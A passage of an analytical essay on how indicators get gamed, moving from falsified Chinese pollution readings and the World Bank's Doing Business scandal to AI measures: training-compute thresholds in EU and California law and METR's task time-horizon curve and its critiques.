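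Cities had some freedom to choose when to switch, and an official might have picked a season with clean air to hide the jump. Greenstone and colleagues therefore looked separately at cities that switched on the government's deadline. They estimated the jump in each of 74 cities and found statistically significant underreporting in 33. Underreporting was worse in poorer and more polluted cities, and it went well beyond the small adjustments near the cut-off that Ghanem and Zhang had looked for.

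The false readings probably affected people's health as well as officials' careers. Online searches for face masks tripled after automated monitoring began, according to a University of Chicago summary of the work by Greenstone and colleagues. The government was also telling people more about pollution at the time, so the new readings may not explain the whole increase.

An independent instrument had made the official numbers hard to believe, and automation then took over most of the reporting from the officials who were judged on those numbers. This worked well, but people could still tamper with the sensors. In October 2016, police in Xi'an arrested five environmental officials for stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes of air-quality detectors, according to Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017). That December, China's top court and prosecutors made such tampering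 a crime. RT Magazine's *Local monitoring stations under report air pollution in China* describes a later comparison of local and American monitors in five large cities, which still found statistically significant differences. The monitors' locations could explain some of these differences.

### How the World Bank ranked countries

The World Bank, which lends to governments for development, began publishing data on business regulation in the early 2000s. Its *Doing Business* reports grew from five indicators for 133 countries to twelve for 190, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*. The Bank used ten of the twelve to calculate an overall "ease of doing business" score and ranking.

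Most of the data came from questionnaires. The Bank asked local lawyers, accountants and other specialists about an imaginary standard company, for example how many steps, how many days and how much money it would take to register. Bank staff reconciled their answers and checked them against the law. In the later reports, each measure then became a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (worst value − country's value) ÷ (worst value − best value)

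Suppose the best possible time to register a company is 0 days and the worst is 100. A country that cuts the time from 27 days to one gains 26 points on that measure. Registration time was one of four equally weighted measures in one of ten equally weighted areas, so the overall score rises by 0.65 points. The ranking kept only the order of countries' scores, and a gain of this size could move a country up several places.

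The Bank ranked countries deliberately. It first published the data without a ranking, then lists of the best and worst performers, and from 2006 a full ranking. Bank staff explained in a 2005 paper, quoted in *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019), that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win".

### What governments did to climb

Governments wanted to rise in the Doing Business ranking. Vladimir Putin set Russia the goal of moving from 120th place in 2011 to 20th in 2018. By 2015, more than 50 countries had committees that used the indicators to plan reforms. Between 2010 and 2017, the ranking received more media mentions than seven rival indexes combined, according to Doshi and colleagues.

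It is harder to tell how many reforms the ranking caused. The share of countries requiring fewer than six procedures to start a business rose from 13% in 2002 to half in 2014, but deregulation was already popular. Doshi and colleagues tested whether progress sped up when the full ranking arrived in 2006. After allowing for the existing trend, they found a break in two of four measures. The immediate effect was a reduction of about 5% in the cost of starting a business and 2% in the number of procedures, but neither result was statistically strong. The Bank had introduced the ranking in stages, so a sharp break was unlikely.

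Their experiment gives clearer evidence that a bad rank could deter investors, which was one reason governments cared about the ranking. They recruited 150 American investment professionals and described an unnamed emerging economy, using real figures for India. Some learned that it ranked 30th for ease of doing business, others that it ranked 130th, and the rest saw no rank. On a seven-point scale, those who saw the rank of 30 were 1.1 points more willing to recommend investing than those who saw 130. Those who saw 130 were also about one point less willing than those who saw no rank, while a rank of 30 was not significantly better than none. The experiment measured stated willingness rather than actual investment.

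India's government acted on that fear. Narendra Modi, who became prime minister in 2014, promised to raise the country from about 130th place to 50th and later to 30th. Within about a month of his announcement, officials had drawn up 46 proposals that closely followed the Bank's indicators. The government also ranked India's own states similarly and lobbied the Doing Business team for better scores. India later climbed 30 places in one year, to 100th.

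Some of these reforms surely helped businesses, but others may have served mainly to improve a country's ranking. Countries with reform committees gained about 1.03 places per reform, against 0.55 for other countries, which suggests that they chose reforms for their effect on the ranking. Doshi and colleagues take no position on whether the reforms were good, but they cite Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, who compared the indicators with the Bank's own surveys of firms and found that the formal rules had little to do with what firms experienced. In some countries with bad scores for construction permits, firms got their permits faster than in countries with good scores. A government could improve its score without falsifying data by changing the rule that the Bank measured and leaving the waiting time as it was, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

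### The altered data and the end of the series

Doubts about the Bank's conduct became public in January 2018, when its chief economist, Paul Romer, told *The Wall Street Journal* that changes in method had unfairly lowered Chile's rank. In August 2020, the Bank suspended the report because of irregularities in the data. A review that December found improper changes affecting four countries: China in the 2018 edition, and Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. With the correct data, China would have ranked 85th instead of 78th, although the changes had raised its score by less than one point.

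WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank had hired to investigate, reported in September 2021 that aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, had pressured staff to improve China's position. When staff were pressured, the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital, and China was important to those negotiations. Georgieva, who headed the International Monetary Fund by the time the report came out, rejected the findings, and the Fund's board kept her in her post. The Bank ended *Doing Business* in September 2021. Its replacement, *Business Ready*, adds surveys of firms and publishes scores by topic, with no overall ranking.

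### Why the ranking was easier to bend

Chinese officials falsified air-pollution readings for years, so measuring a physical quantity does not by itself prevent gaming, but it does let outsiders check the results. Satellites could estimate particle levels over a Chinese city independently of local officials, and researchers could compare those estimates with the official series years later. Nobody could do this for the number of days a hypothetical company would need to register in Shanghai. When surveys of firms disagreed with the ranking, the Bank could reply that it was measuring the law and not its enforcement.

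A measure based on judgement can also change without anyone inventing a number. Staff decide which expert to believe, which law applies and how to weigh the parts, and most of these choices have several defensible answers. A manager who wants a better result for one country can ask staff to reconsider the doubtful ones. Because countries' scores are close together, changing a few of these decisions is enough to improve that country's rank.

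The Bank also depended on the governments it ranked, which owned it, borrowed from it and supplied its capital. The US embassy had its own political interests in China, but it didn't need Beijing's money or approval to keep its monitor running. La Nauze suggests that residents may have trusted the embassy's data because the embassy had nothing to gain by changing them.

AI companies that test their own models and publish the scores are in a similar position to Chinese cities before pollution readings were automated. An outside evaluator that relies on those companies for access or income is closer to the World Bank. In both earlier cases, the pressure to manipulate the figures came from their influence. Officials altered readings only for the pollutant that decided their grades, and China's place in the ranking was worth altering because investors and prime ministers paid attention to it.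 An AI indicator that nobody acts on might stay free of manipulation for years, but that would be weak evidence of how it would hold up once a regulator used it.

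## Training compute: the most physical candidate

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Of the numbers people publish about AI, it is the closest to a count of CO2 molecules, because it counts physical events and requires no weighting or test questions. The European Union and California already use it to decide which models deserve extra scrutiny, so developers have a reason to care whether their models fall above or below a threshold.

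### How outsiders estimate it

If a developer publishes the size of its model and the amount of text it used, anyone can estimate the compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations, which makes six. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is:

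6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The other direct method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the utilisation, which is the share of top speed the chips achieve in practice. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, 16,000 of them would need about 69 days to match the figure for Llama.

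Many developers publish neither set of numbers. In those cases Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps the main public database of AI models, has estimated compute from test scores. It fits a curve to models whose compute is known and reads off the compute that a given score implies. When Epoch checked the method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Epoch doesn't use the method for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores also depend on computing done after training. A more basic problem is that a compute figure inferred from test scores adds no information about a model beyond the scores themselves.

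The database labels each estimate by its likely error. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a "Confident" figure is accurate within a factor of 3, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "Speculative" one within a factor of 30, in either direction. By comparison, NOAA's CO2 readings are accurate to about one part in two thousand.

### Growth and missing figures

The long-run trend is clear despite these errors because the growth has been so large. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4 to 6), doubling every 5.2 months. The total increase over that period is a factor of about 10,000.

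Recent values are much harder to find. In September 2026, Epoch's largest known training run was still that of Grok 4, which xAI had released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch labels the estimate "Speculative", so the true number could be anywhere from 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^28. Had the record kept growing fivefold a year, it would have passed 3 × 10^27 by then. It seems likelier that developers have carried out larger runs whose compute outsiders can't estimate than that the largest runs stopped growing. Anthropic's spending on computing, for example, is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

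Little public data on training compute remains. Epoch AI's 2026 table of models includes 17 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta released between February and June 2026, and it has no compute figure for any of them. Some older estimates are missing too. Epoch's mid-2025 list put Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but the 2026 table leaves that entry blank. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive systems.

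The AI Index takes its data on models from Epoch, so it is not an independent check on Epoch's figures. Unlike atmospheric CO2, training compute has only one main public series, which increasingly depends on what companies disclose.

### Thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

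A provider whose model crosses the line can contest the resulting presumption by arguing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the duties lapse if the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases to the public.

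California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer above the threshold must publish a report on each new frontier model when it deploys it, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The revenue test exempts small companies and academic groups from the framework requirement, which a compute threshold alone would not do.

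Both thresholds are fixed, but the largest training runs keep growing. GPT-4 was the first model above 10^25, in March 2023, and Epoch estimates it used 2.1 × 10^25. The largest known run is now 50 times the EU threshold. By mid-2025, Epoch had identified 33 models above that threshold and another 22 that it couldn't rule out. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030 (61 to 528, depending on investment).

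The AI Act obliges the Commission to adjust the Act's threshold when technology requires it. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted it raised, partly to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can make the change by itself. In April 2026 it still hadn't committed to one, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027.

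Raising the threshold would make the series inconsistent over time. The number of models above 10^25 has measured the same thing since 2023, apart from errors in the estimates, but each year it becomes less useful for identifying unusual models. A threshold that moved with the frontier would still identify the leading models, but the count would stay roughly flat however dangerous those models became.

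### Does more compute mean more risk?

The argument from compute to risk has two steps. More compute makes a model more capable, and a more capable model could do more harm. The second step covers only the hazard, since compute doesn't affect whether hospitals, for example, install software fixes. The first step held up well for years, but several developments have weakened the link between compute and capability.

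Improvements in training methods are the best measured of these. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At eight months per halving, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 23 in three years. If that rate has continued, a result that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 took about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP in 2026, far below either legal threshold.

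Epoch's 2026 table allows a rough check on recent models. It lists each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Label | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | Confident | 140.6 |
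| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 146.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 148.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | Likely | 149.7 |

DeepSeek-V3.2, released five months after Grok 4, scored about as well with an estimated 1/120 of the compute. Errors in the estimates could make that gap much smaller. If Grok 4's figure is 30 times too high and DeepSeek's is right, Grok 4 used only 4 times as much. The scores also have error margins of several points, and two models that do equally well on benchmarks aren't necessarily equally dangerous. Still, the last four models in the table all have estimates below the EU's threshold, and the last of them scores level with GPT-5.

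Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers, can by contrast add a lot of ability to an existing model. DeepSeek, for instance, built its reasoning model R1 by training its earlier V3 further. Epoch's projection counts the two as a single model, which keeps the counting manageable but hides the ability that the further training added. The formula above doesn't cover this stage well either, because the model generates much of its own practice material and developers seldom publish how much.

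Training compute also excludes the compute that a model uses at run time. Letting a model work longer on a question often improves its answer without adding to its training compute. According to Epoch's *AI scaling*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and ability. A developer has a large model produce answers and trains a smaller one to imitate them. The smaller model gains some of the larger one's ability with little compute, and counting only its own training leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Careful choice of data can have a similar effect. The AI Index reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, does about as well on several benchmarks. That is far from showing that the two are equally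 capable overall, but someone looking only at compute would not have expected them to be close on any of those benchmarks.

### The dispute over thresholds

Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, made many of these points in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that small models often outperform much larger ones. She concluded that a fixed threshold would probably fail to reduce risk. She preferred thresholds that change as the field does, and an index that combines several measures of risk.

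Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but for a narrower purpose. They wanted it as a first filter, to pick out the models that regulators should then examine by other means. They agreed that it is an imperfect proxy and should not be used alone to decide what safeguards a model needs. They valued it as a filter because it is easy to obtain, outsiders can verify it, and a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no finished model to test.

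The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the EU's rule works much as Heim and Koessler recommended. Exceeding the compute threshold triggers an examination, and both the provider and the Commission can argue that the number is misleading in a particular case. Such a filter should be judged by how many models it wrongly catches and how many it wrongly lets through.

Events since 2024 have favoured Hooker on both counts. Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes Inflection-2 from 2023 and Aramco's Metabrain, which few people would now call frontier models, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls just below. Outside verification, one of the advantages Heim and Koessler claimed, has also become much harder now that companies have stopped publishing the inputs. A regulator with legal powers can still demand them, so the threshold may still work as law even as it fails as a public indicator.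 It also still reliably excludes the thousands of small models that nobody needs to examine.

### Staying under a line

A developer that wanted to stay below a threshold would have several options, most of them ordinary engineering. It could choose better data, distil a larger model, use less compute in training and more at run time, or start from a model that somebody else has trained. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A plain count of operations also ignores number formats. Modern chips often work with shorter, less precise numbers, but the count treats an 8-bit multiplication the same as a more demanding 32-bit one.

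A company may do any of this just to make training cheaper, without considering the law, so avoidance is hard to prove. This also differs from the falsified pollution readings in China, because a developer who reaches the same capability with less compute really has reduced its compute. But the hazard that compute was supposed to indicate remains the same.

Ghanem and Zhang's check for suspicious readings around a cut-off would suit AI models, but the data are too poor for it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimate is 3% below the EU's line, with a margin of error of a factor of 10. The true figure could easily be above the line or far below it, so the closeness is no evidence that DeepSeek aimed for it. Estimates near the line can also depend heavily on judgement. Inflection said it had used 40% of GPT-4's compute for Inflection-2.5, which would mean 8.4 × 10^24, but Epoch entered 1.0 × 10^25 because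 it reasoned that the model must have taken at least as much compute as its weaker predecessor.

### Counting chips and buildings instead

Even if the compute used for individual models is becoming harder to track, researchers can still measure the hardware. Chip makers report sales to their investors, and Epoch tracks large data centres with satellite images and building permits. Neither method needs the AI company's cooperation. To add up different chips, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing power.

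| Measure | Recent value | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Installed AI computing capacity worldwide | 17.1 million H100-equivalents (AI Index 2026) | 3.3 times a year since 2022 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 | 2.5 times a year since 2024 |
| Largest known data centre | 1.5 million H100-equivalents (Colossus 2, Memphis) | Doubling about every 7 months since August 2024 |
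| Power capacity of AI data centres | 29.6 gigawatts (AI Index 2026) | Slower than computing capacity |

Counting chips or measuring electricity use can understate the growth in computing power. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of the AI chips known as TPUs grew by about 65% in number but doubled in computing power, because the newer chips were faster. Epoch found that the power needed to train a frontier model was doubling every year while training compute grew about fourfold a year, because of more efficient chips, less precise arithmetic and longer training runs.

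Installed capacity is harder to hide than a training run, but it is a less direct measure of risk. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together probably used less than half. Even their share is a poor guide to any one model. OpenAI used most of its 2024 research and development compute for research and experiments, and only a minority for final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Total capacity is also the same whether a company uses its chips to train a more dangerous model, serve more customers or test safeguards.

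A slowdown in compute growth would also be ambiguous. Longer training runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, and runs of more than about nine months probably don't make economic sense. Frontier developers were on course to reach that limit around 2027. Compute growth might then slow for reasons unrelated to safety, while better methods kept making models more capable.

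Capacity limits what developers can train, but the limit is now very high. A single training run using all of Colossus 2 at 40% utilisation would pass the EU's threshold in under five hours and match Grok 4's estimated training compute in about ten days.

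## METR's time horizon: the closest thing to a famous curve

The best-known measure of what AI models can do, as opposed to the compute used to train them, is the time horizon from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR plots time horizons against models' release dates, and the result is a steep exponential curve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that Jacob Steinhardt compared it to the Keeling curve of atmospheric CO2 in February 2026 and suggested that it could play the same role for AI risk.

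Much of the time horizon's appeal is that it is expressed as a length of time. Anyone can picture a job that takes an hour or a day, while most benchmark scores are percentages that mean little outside the test.

### How METR calculates it

The method needs tasks that range from trivial to very long. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

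| Skilled-human time | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Speed up a program for testing trading strategies, aiming for a factor of 30 |

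METR hired professionals to attempt the tasks and timed them. The first version used more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.

Each model then attempts the same tasks by itself, and a program scores the results. METR currently runs every task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then fits a logistic curve for each model, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

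ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log2(t)

Here p is the probability of success and t is the human time. More capable models have a higher a, and the slope b is how fast success falls each time the task length doubles. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is the t at which log2(t) equals a ÷ b.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3, so the task must be 2.3 doublings shorter than 8 hours, or about 1.6 hours. This fits Kwa and colleagues' 2025 finding that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth of 50% horizons. The same model would complete about 92% of half-hour tasks and 23% of 32-hour tasks. Its 99% horizon would be about two and a half minutes by the formula, but METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take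 many more tasks, all very short.

A time horizon of 8 hours refers to tasks that take humans about 8 hours. Models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and a model tends to either succeed or fail consistently on any one task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if each attempt had been independent.

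### Three versions of the series

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the most capable models, had a time horizon of around 50 minutes. The time horizons of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Most of the original tasks took humans eight hours or less, and models were getting close to that limit (METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026)). In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228 (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026)). The two versions share 155 tasks, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate studies would be (*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026)).

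The latest version, from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, came out on 20 November 2026 and added much longer tasks. Public models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. To convert a doubling time into yearly growth:

growth per year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

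| Doubling time | Growth per year | A one-hour horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 hours |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 102 hours |

Forecasts therefore depend heavily on which doubling time they use, and the press has reported several. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) gives seven months, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months for the original graph. The most likely reason for the difference is that growth sped up, so a line through recent models is steeper than one that starts in 2019. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including METR's horizon and Epoch's own capabilities index.

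METR can link its versions to some extent by running old models on new tasks. The 228-task data include GPT-4, for example, with a horizon of about 4 minutes. NOAA did something similar when it recalculated its old CO2 readings, but it could test both of its instruments against the same reference gases. METR has no equivalent standard, since the length of a new task depends on whom METR finds to time it, and a 30-hour task may differ from a 3-hour task in more than length.

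### Running out of long tasks

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would rise from about 5 hours to about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for the newly released Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already looked much too low.

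The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top is more than 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings. That is about two years of progress at the older pace of seven months per doubling, or 13 months at the newer pace. A CO2 reading with a comparable error could not have shown whether the level had risen since the year before.

The cause was saturation. Only 19 tasks in the set took humans more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the data provide little information about the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. METR had also had to estimate human times most often for the longest tasks.

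In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to the graph and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It added no more points until November. Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 all came out without a published horizon, and METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) had suggested that "the most famous chart in AI" might soon be obsolete.

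The November tasks restored some of the range but made forecasts harder to check. In March, Cotra guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year if anyone could still measure them on the same kind of task. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours was close to her original forecast, but it came from different tasks, so nobody can tell from these numbers which of her forecasts was better.

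Harder tasks may not be enough to keep the series going. Cotra wonders whether a time horizon still makes sense once tasks take several weeks. Debugging one failing test is hard to split between people because each step depends on the one before. A month-long software project is easier to divide, and projects that take years nearly always consist of smaller pieces that different people do in parallel. METR already doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, a model that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, and a horizon of 1,000 hours would not mean much. Cotra thinks splitting up projects for a model probably won't fully work, since dividing a project cleanly takes a lot of skill and time. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring how long a task would take a large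 team instead of one person.

### Press, policy and markets

Few technical measures have reached as wide an audience as this graph. A *New York Times* article, republished as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), calls it an industry-wide obsession and compares it to Moore's law, the observation that the density of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady rate. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who described it as many people's first introduction to the idea that AI will be a big deal.

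The graph has also influenced policy debate. foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes it as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large review of the science of AI risks. Nguyen and Fithian credit it with helping to start the campaign to slow down AI development, whose supporters include Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. They also presume, without offering evidence, that it convinced many people of the returns on investing in AI.

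People misread the graph, however, even though its unit is familiar. MIT students misread the Keeling curve too, but they knew what it measured, whereas some readers misunderstand what METR's graph measures. Coast FM reported that AI is getting "twice as good" every seven months. A doubled horizon means models can do tasks twice as long, which doesn't necessarily make them twice as good at anything. METR also has to explain on its website that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs, partly because horizons probably differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

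### Unrealistic tasks and thin baselines

Transformer's essay objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that its human baselines are thin. METR accepts much of the first complaint. Its tasks come with complete instructions and clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR's *Notes* cite a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests.

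METR responds that making tasks more realistic lowers the curve more than it changes its slope. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. Kwa and colleagues did not rule out slower progress on real software engineering work.

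The human times may be too long or too short. METR typically has about four attempts per task, and for 29% of the 228 tasks it uses an expert's value because too few people succeeded or the timings were not valid. Only 286 of 558 attempts at tasks from its largest source succeeded, and the failures don't count towards a task's length. A review of the METR paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, adds that testers had an eight-hour limit. Excluding failures and limiting the time both make long tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have needed longest are left out of the average.

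But the testers were new to the code they worked on. On problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor 8 hours would take someone who knew the project between 27 and 96 minutes.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated how much all this matters. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Even large errors in level correspond to short delays on an exponential curve, and at 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 is just over four months. These results are a good reason to watch the slope, as foxphilip advises.

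This defence works only if the errors are about the same for short and long tasks. If METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger testers, that would distort the doubling time itself. ErnestScribbler could not test whether this happened and has asked METR for the data.

### Equal steps that are not equal

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In an October 2026 reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and used data from 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficulty rises with human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere rises almost as METR assumes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the graph.

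They tested their curve by fitting it to some groups of tasks and predicting the results on the others. It was more accurate than METR's on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two methods give nearly the same results for the strongest models, so the finding changes the curve's earlier values more than its recent ones.

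Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these ability scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and better than the corrected horizons did. METR's numbers therefore seem to be a good measure of models' ability on these tasks, but it is less certain that they can be read as minutes of human time. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relationship will stay straight for tasks longer than today's. Another flat stretch among the longest tasks would make horizons shoot up while ability barely changed.

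### OpenAI's and Google's internal data

Companies can observe how models perform on work that their employees need done. OpenAI published such data on 18 November 2026, and Google has released figures with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) makes the sharpest numerical challenge to the METR curve so far. He compares horizons at 80% success and finds that METR-style estimates for the same models are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. For the most capable models on 1 September, he gets a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI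 and 9 minutes at Google.

Naam derived the long horizons in this comparison from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from METR measurements. METR's figure in November was up to 27 hours at 50% success, a much easier standard than 80%. If 80% horizons are still about a fifth as long, METR's would be around 5.4 hours. Even then, the gap would be large, at 27 times OpenAI's figure rather than 133 times.

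Some of it may come from requests that nobody could fulfil. METR made sure that a human had completed each of its original tasks at least once, but an employee may ask for something impossible or leave out necessary information. If 15% of requests were impossible, a model would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. This could drastically shorten an 80% horizon for reasons that have little to do with the model. Naam responds in an addendum to this objection and to the suggestion that Anthropic, which has released less data, may be far ahead.

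Whether the gap is constant matters more. If it stayed at 27-fold, performance on employees' tasks would be about 17 months behind the METR curve at the current pace, and the curve would still be a useful guide to what was coming. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict. A few months of data from one company aren't enough to settle this, but if the pattern continues, it will undermine the argument that METR's slope is reliable even if its levels are not.

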